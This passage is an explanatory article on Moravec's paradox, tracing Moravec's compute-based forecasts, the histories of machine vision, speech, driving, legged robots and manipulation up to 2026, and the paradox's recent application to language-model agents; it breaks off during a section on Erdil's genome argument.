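# Moravec's paradox restated for language models: easy knowledge and hard persistence

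## What Moravec observed and what he predicted, 1976 to 1998

Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks people find hard are often easy for machines, while perception and movement, which people find easy, are hard for machines. It is named after Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who tried in his early research to get a camera-equipped vehicle across cluttered ground without hitting anything. For decades, people applied the paradox mostly to robots. From 2024, several writers applied it to language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next and can then answer questions and write prose and computer code. These models could answer expert questions but could not complete an ordinary job from start to finish.

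To attempt such a job, a language model has to work as an agent, repeatedly acting through tools such as a web browser, seeing the result and choosing its next action. Persistence means continuing to make progress on one task over many steps without stopping early, repeating itself or losing track of where it is. Error recovery means noticing and fixing its own mistakes before they ruin the result. Staying on task means keeping to the assigned goal and its limits throughout a long run. An agent that copies down a wrong figure and builds on it for fifty steps has failed at error recovery, even if it persisted.

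Whether this newer difficulty is the same kind of thing as the old one depends on what Moravec claimed, which was more than the sentence people usually quote. In that sentence, from *Mind Children*, a book on the future of robots, Moravec (1988) wrote that computers reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers with comparative ease, but that it is "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. This is a claim about which tasks are hard for machines. Moravec also proposed a theory of why this pattern exists and forecast when the difficulty would end. The three claims need separate tests, because the pattern could be real even if the theory is wrong, and the theory could be right even if the dates are badly off.

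### The pattern

Moravec had been describing the pattern since he was a student at Stanford. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) noted that AI programs played chess at a good amateur level and, in many ways, did algebra and calculus better than most people with experience in those fields. Their visual skills went as far as deciding whether a screw was at the end of a shaft. Results were most disappointing in the things people do most naturally, "seeing, hearing and common sense reasoning".

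The contrast had surprised researchers. Moravec recounts in *The Universal Robot* that programs in 1965 could already prove theorems, solve calculus problems and play good checkers. In the early 1970s, groups at MIT and Stanford connected television cameras and robot arms to their computers so that the programs could collect information for themselves. The pure reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot control programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table and often failed completely, performing well below the level of a six-month-old child. Nearly two decades later the gap remained. Carnegie Mellon had produced two desk-sized computers that ranked among the world's hundred best chess players, but someone had to type in the moves. A robot that could find and move ordinary chess pieces would have been complex and unreliable.

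Moravec counted common-sense knowledge, as well as physical skills, among the things that are hard for machines. For example, a medical diagnosis program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle because it had no model of people, diseases or bicycles. By 1998 he was also listing social interaction among the skills that machines would master last. The paradox would have little bearing on language models, which have no bodies, if it concerned only physical skills.

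Other researchers were making the same observation. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, wrote in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that "we're least aware of what our minds do best". Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, turned in the 1980s to building machines that sensed and acted without reasoning. He later complained that early AI researchers had equated intelligence with whatever "highly educated male scientists found challenging", such as chess and symbolic integration, and had left out what a four-year-old does without effort, like telling a coffee cup from a chair. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in *The Language Instinct* (1994) that the main lesson of thirty-five years of AI research was that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard".

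The belief is older than any of these statements. Newell (1983), one of AI's founders, traced it to the years 1955 to 1965 in a history of the field's internal disputes, and called it a "myth". In those years, researchers on pattern recognition and researchers on problem-solving were separating into two fields. Newell seems to have been making a point about the belief's origin. The problem-solvers thought recognition intellectually trivial, and in reaction the idea arose that recognition was the foundation of intelligence and problem-solving was an add-on. Newell gave no evidence that recognition was easy to automate. A few pages later he described AI programs that could prove theorems and play chess but could not manage the "presumably trivial" tasks that make up common sense, which is close to Moravec's complaint.

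### The cause: old skills and expensive ones

Moravec's explanation is evolutionary. For hundreds of millions of years, the survival of humans and their ancestors depended on seeing and moving in the physical world, and natural selection organised large parts of the brain to do this efficiently. Abstract thought is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, so selection has had little time to improve it. People are not very good at it in an absolute sense, but they could not tell until they had computers to compare themselves with.

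Arithmetic is Moravec's clearest case. William Shanks spent several years computing pi by hand and reached 707 digits in 1873, but every digit after the 527th was wrong. In 1989 a computer under test produced more than a billion digits. Moravec judged the average computer of the time to be a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas of rational thought such as chess, and a million times less capable at perception and controlling movement.

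Old skills are also hard to program because they run below awareness. A programmer can write a procedure for long division because people can state the steps, but nobody can state the steps by which they recognise a face. Moravec (2000), in *Ripples and Puddles*, compared calculation to ripples on a deep, turbulent pool. A clerk adding up a column has to suppress most of what the brain is doing (the feel of the chair, the noise down the hall, family worries) to use the tiny part that the sum requires. A seventeenth-century calculator with a few cogwheels has nothing to suppress, and it adds better than the clerk. Perception, by contrast, depends on the billions of noisy signals under the surface.

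The other part of the cause is the amount of computation required. If selection has made the visual system efficient, a computer will probably need to do a comparably large amount of computation to see as well as a person. Reasoning uses brain tissue that is poorly organised for the purpose, so a modest machine can match human performance at it.

These two halves have different consequences for the future. How long ago a skill evolved doesn't determine how much computation it needs, and the evolutionary half alone can't be used to predict when machines should catch up. But a shortage of computing power does end at some point, and Moravec thought he could estimate when.

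### The retina as a yardstick

Moravec's method was to find a part of the nervous system whose function engineers had already reproduced, count the instructions their programs needed, and scale up. *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976) first used this method to compare human vision with the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories. The PDP-10 took at least 160 seconds to perform one simple operation on a million-point picture. Moravec estimated that the human visual system performs 10,000 such operations every second, which made the computer 1.6 million times too slow. He then reduced this gap by a factor of about ten because a clever program could skip parts of a picture.

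The version usually cited, from Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), is based on the retina alone. The retina is a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, with about 100 million neurons and a million output fibres. Each fibre signals an edge or motion in one small patch of the image, and the whole retina processes about ten images of a million points each per second. Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions to detect one edge or motion. Computing speeds below are in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second.

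100 instructions × 1,000,000 detections × 10 times a second = 1,000 MIPS for the retina

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 (the size of the brain relative to the retina) = 100,000,000 MIPS for the brain

The first line is fairly reliable, since people had written the programs and could count the instructions. The second is much rougher. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. Set against a brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres, those dimensions show only that the brain has at least about 30,000 times the retina's volume. In *The Universal Robot* he had estimated the same billion computations a second for the retina but only ten trillion for the whole brain, a ratio of 10,000.

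In a peer commentary on the 1998 paper, Anders Sandberg doubted that the retina, which is flat and highly optimised, could stand in for the rest of the brain. He compared neuron counts instead of volumes and found that the brain was only 1,000 to 10,000 times larger than the retina by that measure. This would imply a lower estimate of the brain's computing power than Moravec's, though Sandberg concluded the opposite, apparently by mistake. He also made a separate estimate from the traffic between groups of cortical neurons and got ten billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec replied that volume was the better guide, because evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one large one.

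Moravec also used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched positions at a speed equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, or one thirtieth of his estimate for a whole brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. He may have been right, but nobody had measured that efficiency independently, and he could have explained a win by a machine with a tenth or a thousandth of the brain's estimated power nearly as well, so the check adds little support for the estimate.

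These errors are less serious than they sound, at least for the dates. Moravec believed that in the late 1990s computer performance was doubling every year. At that pace, a hundredfold error in the target shifts the date of arrival by about seven years. Even at the older pace of doubling every two years, the shift is about thirteen years. It would be more damaging to his predictions if computing power was never the main obstacle.

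### Thirty years at one MIPS

General computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, yet robots still couldn't see, which is an obvious objection to the computing explanation. Moravec answered that AI researchers never got the benefit, because the power available to a single AI program stayed near 1 MIPS, which he rated as insect brainpower. Budgets fell about as fast as prices. According to Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, researchers had access to ten-million-dollar supercomputers in the mid-1960s, million-dollar machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s, and $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. Each generation was cheaper and more plentiful but ran at roughly the same speed. The power available to a single program climbed only after 1990, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998.

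He had rough evidence that perception improved with computing power. A program running at 1 MIPS can track a white line or spot. At 10 MIPS it can follow complex grey patches, and at 100 it can follow a road, as Carnegie Mellon's experimental self-driving vans had shown. Coarse three-dimensional awareness needs about 1,000 MIPS. He inferred that finding an object in a cluttered bin takes about 10,000 MIPS, because programs needed an hour or so to do it on a 10-MIPS machine.

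That last example is awkward for him, because it shows that a slow computer can do what a fast one does if someone is willing to wait. John McCarthy, the founder of Stanford's AI laboratory, had made the point more than twenty years earlier in his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976). By Moravec's own figures a PDP-10 should be able to process one large image fully in 160,000 seconds, a little under two days, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If brute force was all that vision required, he ought to have been able to demonstrate it on a single picture. McCarthy thought that existing ideas might fail to produce human-level vision even with a billion times more power, and that existing computers, well enough programmed, could reach human-level intelligence. (He did allow that the shortest path might well include the extra power.)

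In the 1978 essay, Moravec in effect replies to McCarthy. Moravec's obstacle-avoiding program needed several minutes of computing for each camera frame, and he often had to process tens of frames, which took hours, to find out whether a change had helped. Many of the ideas he most wanted to try would have slowed the program by another factor of ten or a hundred, so each trial would have taken days or weeks. On this account, researchers don't know in advance which program to run, and a slow machine lets them try very few. This is a better argument than the one from running speed, and McCarthy's arithmetic doesn't refute it.

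The economist Robin Hanson (1998) reopened the question two decades later in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*. He granted that chess, speech and handwriting had improved as computers got faster, but said that many AI researchers had avoided those fields precisely because they looked limited by computing power. They had chosen problems that seemed limited by how much a program knew. If they were right about those problems, faster hardware would not solve them. Moravec replied that McCarthy, Newell and others had made "a giant mistake" in trying to skim intelligence off the conscious surface of thought, and that the unconscious rest needed both trillions of operations a second and terabytes of knowledge. When Hanson asked whether the knowledge would also arrive at the pace of the hardware, Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks could appear in extreme cases, such as if a handful of people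 were suddenly given enormous computers. He added that ten researchers with supercomputers could not do enough trial and error to finish the job early. So even on Moravec's account, the work needed a great deal of human effort as well as fast machines.

Moravec gave a fuller answer to Hanson in the paper itself, describing how programs were starting to get their knowledge from examples. At 10 MIPS, good programs for reading printed text relied on hand-designed detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, some programs could learn unusual typefaces from samples, and the best ones of 1998 learned everything they used. Carnegie Mellon's speech recogniser Sphinx II had learned from hundreds of hours of recordings of thousands of volunteers. This kind of learning addresses both halves of the cause. Nobody has to explain how they recognise a word, because the program uses computing power and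 data to find the regularities itself. Moravec expected factories to train robot programs on computers perhaps a thousand times more powerful than the ones inside the robots, and then to copy the results into every machine they sold.

### The forecast

These observations don't imply a permanent barrier, and Moravec never claimed one. In his 1998 paper, he describes a "landscape of human competence", with arithmetic and rote memorisation in the lowlands, theorem proving and chess in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the high peaks, where people feel at home. Computing power is like rising water. It had begun to cover the lowlands half a century earlier, when machines displaced human calculators and record clerks, and by 1998 it had reached the foothills. Moravec wrote that, at the present rate, the peaks would be under water "within another half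 century", or by about 2048.

Moravec expected the hardware to arrive sooner. The largest supercomputers of 1998 could already do a few million MIPS, within a factor of a hundred of his estimate for the brain. But he thought it unlikely that anyone would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available for less. He focused instead on when enough computing power would cost about $1,000, and extrapolated from the price trend that this would happen in the 2020s.

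*The Universal Robot* had set out the stages in between. Robots of 2000 to 2010 would move around ordinary surroundings and handle most objects, with the brainpower of a reptile and "the personality of a washing machine". Robots of the 2010s would learn from reward and punishment, and those of the 2020s would rehearse a task in simulation before attempting it. In the 2030s engineers would combine these machines with reasoning programs, which the conventional AI industry would have been perfecting all along.

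Moravec had already made one forecast that proved wrong. In his 1978 essay, he predicted that in about ten years a million dollars would buy enough computing power for human equivalence, and supposed that if software kept pace, machines able to think as well as people would begin to appear at the same time. He assumed that the cost of computing would fall a thousandfold within a decade, but by the figures he published later, a thousandfold improvement had been taking about twenty years. He also assumed that somebody would spend a million dollars on the machine, when AI laboratories were moving towards $10,000 workstations.

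Moravec's ten-year estimate ran out in 1988, the year *Mind Children* appeared with a new estimate of forty years. The book's opening sentence, quoted in Kirkus Reviews (1988), expected robots with human intelligence to be "common within fifty years". The dates moved much less after that. The hardware date held steady, since the forty-year estimate and the 1998 hardware forecast both point to the late 2020s. The date for the robots themselves slipped by about a decade. Fifty years from 1988 gives 2038, while the 1998 forecast of flooded peaks gives about 2048. In *Rise of the Robots*, a 1999 magazine article, Moravec expected robot brains to start rivaling human intelligence by 2050.

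Moravec was less sure about how this progress would happen. He expected it to come mainly from robots that perceived and moved, as it had in animals, with a large commercial industry supplying the trial and error. He thought programs that began from reasoning would become more useful over the coming decades but would still lack comprehensive verbal common sense, let alone sensory understanding. He wrote that a shallow puddle of perception will deepen if enough is poured into it, but he only asked "can pools be filled surface down?" about the programs that began from reasoning.

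## How the skills once called hard were learned, 1988 to 2026

Moravec's hard list covered seeing, hearing, moving about and handling things. Five skills from it now have histories long enough to date: recognising objects, recognising speech, driving, moving on legs and handling objects. Three dates matter for each skill: first demonstration, when a machine first shows it; benchmark parity, when a machine matches people on a standard test; and reliable deployment, when people can depend on it in ordinary use. They don't always come in that order.

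### Seeing and hearing

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a neural network to read handwritten digits from the zip codes on American mail. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Training adjusts the strength of the connections until the program's answers match a set of labelled examples, so nobody had to write down what distinguishes a 7 from a 1. By the mid-1990s banks were using later versions to read cheques.

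Ordinary photographs took much longer. From 2010 researchers competed on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in which a program had to name the main object from a list of 1,000 categories and could make five guesses. The best entry of 2011 got about 26% of the photographs wrong. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto cut the error to about 15% with a network of the same general design as LeCun's. In 2015 several networks did better than the 5.1% of a researcher who had practised the task himself. (The list included about 120 breeds of dog, which did him no favours.)

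The design was more than twenty years old by then, so the advance came mostly from more data and faster hardware. The Toronto network learned from 1.2 million photographs labelled by people hired over the internet, and training took five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games. At their rated peak, the two cards could do about three trillion operations a second, or 3 million MIPS if one arithmetic operation counts as one instruction. Running the finished network takes far less, about 1.4 billion operations per picture. At ten pictures a second, the rate Moravec assumed for the retina, that comes to 14,000 MIPS, close to the 10,000 he had guessed for finding an object in a cluttered bin. The match is partly luck, because the network worked on pictures of about 50,000 points and he had assumed a million. But he was also right that training would need a much bigger computer than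 use. Hanson was right to doubt that hardware alone would be enough, since the network could not have been trained without the labelled photographs.

Networks that matched human accuracy on ImageNet did much worse on objects in unusual positions. In 2019 researchers at MIT tested leading networks on photographs of household objects in such positions, including a chair lying on its back, and accuracy fell by 40 to 45 percentage points. People were already using object recognition despite this weakness. In 2015 Google released a photo service that let them search their own pictures by typing "dog" or "beach". Most mistakes in such a search were harmless, but within weeks the service had labelled two Black people as gorillas. By 2026 object recognition is mainly a component of other systems, including the robots described below.

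Speech recognition went into wide use before it matched human accuracy. In 1988 Kai-Fu Lee's program Sphinx, at Carnegie Mellon, recognised continuous speech from speakers it had not been trained on, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Dictation software for continuous speech reached home computers in 1997. The large gains came once researchers replaced much of the older statistical methods with neural networks. In 2011 a Microsoft group used them to cut the share of wrong words in recorded telephone conversations from about 27% to 18%, and in 2012 Google began using them for speech recognition on Android phones. In 2016 Microsoft announced that its system had matched the professional transcribers it tested, with both getting 5.9% of words wrong. IBM then found that more careful transcribers got 5.1% wrong, and Microsoft reached that figure in 2017.

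The supply of training data also grew over the same period. Sphinx learned from about 4,200 sentences read aloud by volunteers, only a few hours of speech, while Whisper, a recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, learned from 680,000 hours. A reasonable date for reliable deployment is 2012, on phones, though one could argue for 1997 for dictation in a quiet office. Some speakers waited much longer. In 2020 a Stanford team tested five commercial systems and found that they got 35% of words wrong for Black American speakers, compared with 19% for white speakers. In 2026 speech recognition is a routine part of phones, cars and video calls, and its main remaining weakness is that it works less well for some groups of speakers than for others.

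### Driving

In 1987 a van developed by Ernst Dickmanns, an engineer at the military university in Munich, drove itself at about 60 miles an hour on an empty stretch of motorway. In 1995 a Carnegie Mellon car steered itself for 98% of a trip from Pittsburgh to San Diego, while people worked the accelerator and brake. Neither vehicle was close to being a product. When the American military research agency DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles across 142 miles of desert in 2004, the best entry covered about seven miles. Five vehicles finished a similar course the next year.

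Google started its self-driving car project, now the company Waymo, in 2009. Benjie Holson, a roboticist at Robust AI, told Scientific American in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* that Waymo was driving on roads that year, but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024. He said this gap between a video of something working and a product on sale is typical, and that most of that time goes into making the product reliable.

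The figure of fifteen years measures how long customers waited for the service, and that wait varied by city. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, dates Waymo's public service to 2020 in Phoenix, 2022 in San Francisco and 2023 in Los Angeles. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that weekly rides grew from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025. By 2026 the company was reporting more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 15 markets, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*.

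The technical advance came partly from learned recognition of cars, people and signs. Waymo's cars also carry laser scanners, which measure distance directly and so avoid much of the problem Moravec worked on, recovering depth from camera pictures. The company added detailed maps and limited where the cars could go. Driving within these limits is a narrower achievement than driving almost anywhere, as a person can, and no vehicle can yet drive under all conditions.

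Within those limits, the safety record is good. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) compared the cars with human drivers in four cities. Companies have to log minor scrapes that people don't report, so the researchers reviewed 736 crashes from several companies and kept the 22% that a person would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, which is 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had in the same places. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where it had driven relatively little.

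IIHS also found 81% fewer injury crashes. Waymo, counting 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, claims 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer with serious injuries. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both analyses rely on crash reports and mileage that Waymo volunteers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) lists two further limits of the insurers' study. It covered no freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen, and driverless cars often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. In *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) calculated from the state regulator's data that nearly 48% of Waymo's miles in California had no rider aboard in the third quarter of 2026.

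Hubbard also counted 161,824 times that quarter when remote staff helped a car, about once every 200 miles, so the service still relied partly on people even though no one sat in the driver's seat.

Freeways have proved harder. Waymo stopped its freeway rides in the spring of 2026 after cars entered construction zones, and resumed them at the end of July. On 5 November three cars drove into a construction zone in California, and the next day one tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. The state then barred the company from its freeways, citing "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo said nobody was hurt in the construction zones but suspended freeway rides in every market. It also filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where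 someone is directing traffic by hand (Engadget, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*). A week after the ban it paused service in San Francisco because cars were stopping in flooded streets. It had already recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles over flooding in May (Engadget, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

A closed lane, a police officer waving cars through and a flooded road are all rare on any one trip. People cope with them because they know what cones, police and deep water mean. Self-driving cars may have failed to detect some of these things, but their failures look more like Moravec's complaint about common sense than his complaint about vision.

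### Legs

In 1996, Honda revealed P2, a humanoid robot that walked and climbed stairs without a cable. Its engineers had worked out the mechanics of balance and programmed them in. Robots built this way stayed slow and fragile for a long time. Five small humanoids raced a marathon distance in Osaka in 2011, and the winner took almost 55 hours, according to Discover. At a DARPA contest for rescue robots in 2015, expensive machines fell over while trying to open doors.

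Learning in simulation changed this. In 2019 a team at ETH Zurich published a controller for a four-legged robot that had learned to walk and recover from falls in a simulator, where thousands of virtual copies could stumble without damaging a real robot. This is close to how Moravec had expected factories to train robots. By 2022 the group's robot could finish an hour-long Alpine hike in the time recommended for human walkers. Four-legged robots were already in commercial use by then, as Boston Dynamics had put its inspection robot Spot on general sale to American businesses in 2020.

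Two-legged robots then overtook people at running. One beat the human half-marathon record in April 2026. In August, at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, two robots beat Usain Bolt's 100-metre record of 9.58 seconds. Roberts, a robotics professor in Queensland, gives the faster of their times as 9.39 seconds. *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the winner of the final finished in under nine seconds. The best robot in 2025 had needed more than twenty, according to SBS's *Faster than Usain Bolt*. Over the same year, the robots' standing high jump rose from 0.95 to 2.88 metres, though Live Science (2026) warns against comparing this with the human record of 2.45 metres, which is for a jump with a run-up.

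Running on a track is an easy test of legged movement. In *Backflips are easy, stairs are hard* (Gordon, 2025), Deepak Pathak, head of the robotics company Skild AI, says of his own robot skipping along a pavement that "apart from the ground, the robot is not interacting with anything". People climbing stairs use sight to correct each movement continuously, and many robots still struggled with stairs in late 2025. Brooks made a similar objection after the half-marathon, telling Scientific American that people who see a robot do one thing well wrongly credit it with a person's general competence. Half of the 50 events in Beijing had no counterpart in the human Olympics or Paralympics, and the robots did much worse at practical work. Nature's *'Robot Olympics' reveal humanoids' rapid progress* (2026) mentions hammering nails as one of the tasks they failed.

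### Hands

Robots have been picking up blocks since the early 1970s. Factory arms became fast and dependable by repeating fixed movements on parts that always arrive in the same place, which removes most of the difficulty. Soft and unfamiliar objects remained difficult. In 2010, a robot at Berkeley reliably folded towels it had not handled before, taking about twenty-five minutes per towel.

In September 2025 Holson published a test made up of 15 household tasks he thought people want robots to do. The tasks fell into five categories (doors, laundry, tools, fingertip work and wet or greasy jobs), each with a bronze, silver and gold task, and he demonstrated them himself. They included spreading peanut butter, using a key, washing a greasy pan and hanging up a dress shirt. He expected robots to complete some of the bronze tasks within a month or two, silver and gold ones over the following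 six months, and the hardest after a year or a year and a half.

He had chosen tasks he thought would force a change of method. Spreading and wiping seemed to need a sense of force, and turning a sock inside out seemed to need a hand with many fingers. He says he "was wrong on all those counts", in remarks reprinted in Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*. Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company, did the tasks in December with cameras and simple pincers. A camera on the robot's wrist shows how far the knife bends and how much the bread squashes, which evidently gives enough information about force.

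Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) explains the method. The company starts with a model already trained on text and pictures from the web, then trains it on a large and varied collection of robot movements, a stage called robot pre-training. For each new task, people guide the robot by remote control, and the company trains the model a little further on recordings of those sessions. Most tasks needed less than nine hours of recordings.

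Scientific American counts 11 of the 15 tasks as completed. The 11 that Physical Intelligence describes include peeling an orange, which its robot managed only with a metal tool. The company considers this a rule violation, not a success, so the strict count is 10. It also left out the dress shirt, because the robot's gripper was too wide to fit inside a sleeve.

A task counts as completed here if a robot did it on video, even if it might not manage it again. The robots succeeded 52% of the time and got 72% of the way through on average. A comparison model, which had learned from the web and the same kind of task recordings but had no robot pre-training, completed none of the tasks and got 9% of the way through on average. All these figures come from the company, which is trying to sell the product. It says it did not do everything possible to raise the success rate, and it was open about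 the tasks the robots failed.

Holson was impressed but told Scientific American that the same robot might fail with a different table, sock or lighting. Each step towards working in more places seems to need about ten times as much data. If nine hours of recordings are enough for one sock on one table, two such steps would take 900 hours, or about half a working year for one operator, and three would take more than four working years. That much recording is practical only if most of what a robot learns from one task carries over to others. Holson now expects useful home robots in six years at the earliest, down from his earlier estimate of fifteen.

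Benjie Holson also set a harder test in early 2026. *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics* lists 15 new tasks, including catching a thrown egg, hammering in a nail, making a bed, separating a yolk from its white and putting on a duvet cover. Some need speed and strength, which the first set hardly tested. Another requires the robot to remove a large ketchup spill completely. Holson added it because critics had complained that robots were waving the sponge about without cleaning anything. No winners appear to have come forward by late 2026, and the trouble robots had with nails in Beijing suggests that at least one task is as hard as he intended.

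Holson noted that parts of the first set were also still unsolved, including the dress shirt, peeling the orange without a tool, and a self-closing door that the robot has to push. In April a Chinese company, Xingdong Era, claimed to have peeled the orange by hand and beaten Physical Intelligence's times for the key and the sock. The claim appears in a short news item, GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026), which is thin evidence.

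Robots can now do longer jobs too. Figure, another robot maker, showed a humanoid doing 61 actions in a row over four minutes, and in March 2026 Physical Intelligence announced a form of memory for tasks longer than ten minutes. Commercial use is well behind these demonstrations. The head of FedEx said in early 2026 that robots for loading and unloading trucks were still at the pilot stage, according to Robots and Startups, and the head of Boston Dynamics put robots in homes perhaps five to ten years away. Brooks thinks even these forecasts are far too optimistic, and calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to take over people's manual jobs within decades and do them as well and more cheaply.

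### Why hands came last

Moravec would say that handling objects is an old, unconscious skill. Physical Intelligence accepts this but sees the paradox as a problem of scarce data. Language models learn from what people write, and nobody posts instructions for moving an arm to clean a greasy pan, because everyone already knows how and nobody could put it into words. Telling a robot to pick up the knife doesn't help if it can't already pick things up. A machine could learn the skill from examples, but somebody has to make them first. Karol Hausman, one of the company's founders, says in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task* that the internet holds no free supply of robot actions, so the company has to create its own.

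The comparison model is the best evidence for this view. It had web knowledge of peanut butter and knives but still failed every task, and robot pre-training accounted for the difference. However, one company's test of one pair of models can't settle how widely the explanation applies, or show that enough further data would raise 52% to the reliability a household needs.

The explanation fits the order in which machines learned the other skills. Photographs were already on the web when researchers needed them, and labelling them was cheap. Recorded speech was plentiful. A simulator can supply endless practice at walking, because a foot's contact with the ground is fairly easy to model, whereas grease, cloth and peanut butter are not. Evolutionary age predicts the order less well. Seeing and walking are much older than dexterous hands, so on Moravec's theory machines should have learned them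 later. One could defend the theory by pointing out that handling objects relies on sight and touch, which are also very old, but then the theory no longer predicts much about the order.

The supply of data explains progress in driving less well. Test cars can record as much driving as a company will pay for, yet Waymo took eleven years from the project's start to open a public service. The harm a mistake can do seems to matter more. A wrong turn into a construction zone can kill someone, while a wrong photo label usually wastes a second of the user's time.

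| Skill | First demonstration | Benchmark parity | Reliable deployment | Demonstration to parity | Demonstration to deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object recognition | 1989, handwritten digits | 2015, ImageNet photographs | 2015, photo search | 26 years | 26 years |
| Speech recognition | 1988, continuous speech with 1,000 words | 2017, telephone conversations | 2012, phones | 29 years | 24 years |
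| Driving | 1987, empty motorway | 2024, crash rate on city streets | 2020, taxi service in Phoenix | 37 years | 33 years |
| Legged movement | 1996, walking and stairs | 2026, running on a track | 2020, four-legged inspection robots | 30 years | 24 years |
| Handling objects | early 1970s, blocks | not reached | not reached for household work | over 50 years so far | over 50 years so far |

The skills in the first four rows were all deployed before the machines had reached parity. Businesses found uses for imperfect machines, such as dictation that the user can correct, or a robot that carries a camera round a factory. Driving had to follow this order, because nobody could measure the crash rate of driverless cars until they were on the road. The parity date for driving is the last year of the insurers' data and doesn't mark any change.

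The intervals in the last two columns are long partly because they run from a narrow demonstration to a broad use. They are much shorter when the demonstration and the use are similarly broad. Reading digits took about seven years to get from the laboratory to the banks. Recognising ordinary photographs took three years, from the Toronto network to photo search, and Waymo's taxis took eleven. For household chores, the comparable demonstration is probably the one from December 2025, and Holson's minimum of six years would fit within this range of three to eleven years.

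## The paradox applied to language models, 2024 to 2025

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, published FrontierMath, a benchmark of hundreds of new problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. A skilled mathematician might need hours or days to solve one. Leading language models scored above 90% on older mathematics tests but solved less than 2% of the FrontierMath problems.

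Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI, responded with a post about what such benchmarks miss, quoted in The Decoder's *AI benchmark FrontierMath exposes the relativity of measuring artificial intelligence*. He wrote that models could solve complex closed problems if someone served up the description "neatly on a platter", but struggled to "coherently string together long, autonomous, problem-solving sequences" that a person would find very easy. In his view, they were moving into expert territory, yet "you wouldn't hire them over a person for the most menial jobs". He saw this as another case of Moravec's paradox and wanted tests of "all the 'easy' stuff that is secretly hard".

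A closed problem has a definite answer and comes with everything the solver needs. Most menial jobs are not like that. Someone who sorts a company's post has to find out that the accounts department has moved, remember it the next morning, and notice when a parcel has gone to the old floor.

Models have improved a great deal at expert tasks since then. In August 2025 the programmer Steve Newman, in Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, called AI performance on FrontierMath arguably superhuman, and by September 2026 Epoch AI's *AI in math* showed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leading on mathematics benchmarks. Karpathy's view of models' persistence has changed too. In October 2025 he was still predicting a "decade of agents" in an interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, but by February 2026, according to Simon Willison (2026), he thought coding agents had basically begun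 to work in December 2025.

Karpathy had made a related complaint in July 2024, using the phrase "jagged intelligence" for models that solved hard mathematics but answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Comparing two decimals takes one step, however, whereas the November post was about long sequences of steps. Andrew Ng, who had led AI research at Google and Baidu, came closer to the question of task length in 2017. He offered a "highly imperfect rule of thumb" that machines could do, now or soon, almost anything that takes a typical person less than a second of thought. Networks could recognise photographs by then, so some of the instant, effortless tasks that Moravec had listed as hard had become easy for machines. Neither Ng's rule, which sorts tasks by how long a person needs for them, nor Karpathy's contrast depends on evolution.

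### Erdil's argument from the genome

A month after Karpathy's post, Ege Erdil (2024), in *Moravec’s paradox and its implications*, tried to repair the evolutionary explanation. Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch, thought that judging by a skill's age alone gave the wrong answer in some cases. Basic communication is very old, for instance, but computers exchange information far faster than people do.

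Erdil's repair starts with how much information the genome can store. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, so recording their strengths at one byte each would take 100 terabytes. Erdil puts the human genome at about 400 megabytes, though its three billion base pairs would take up 750 megabytes at two bits each. Either size is more than 100,000 times too small for such a record, and people share a good part of their genome with plants, which have no brains. The genome therefore has room only for a general design, meaning the brain's layout, how its connections change with experience, and some basic instincts.

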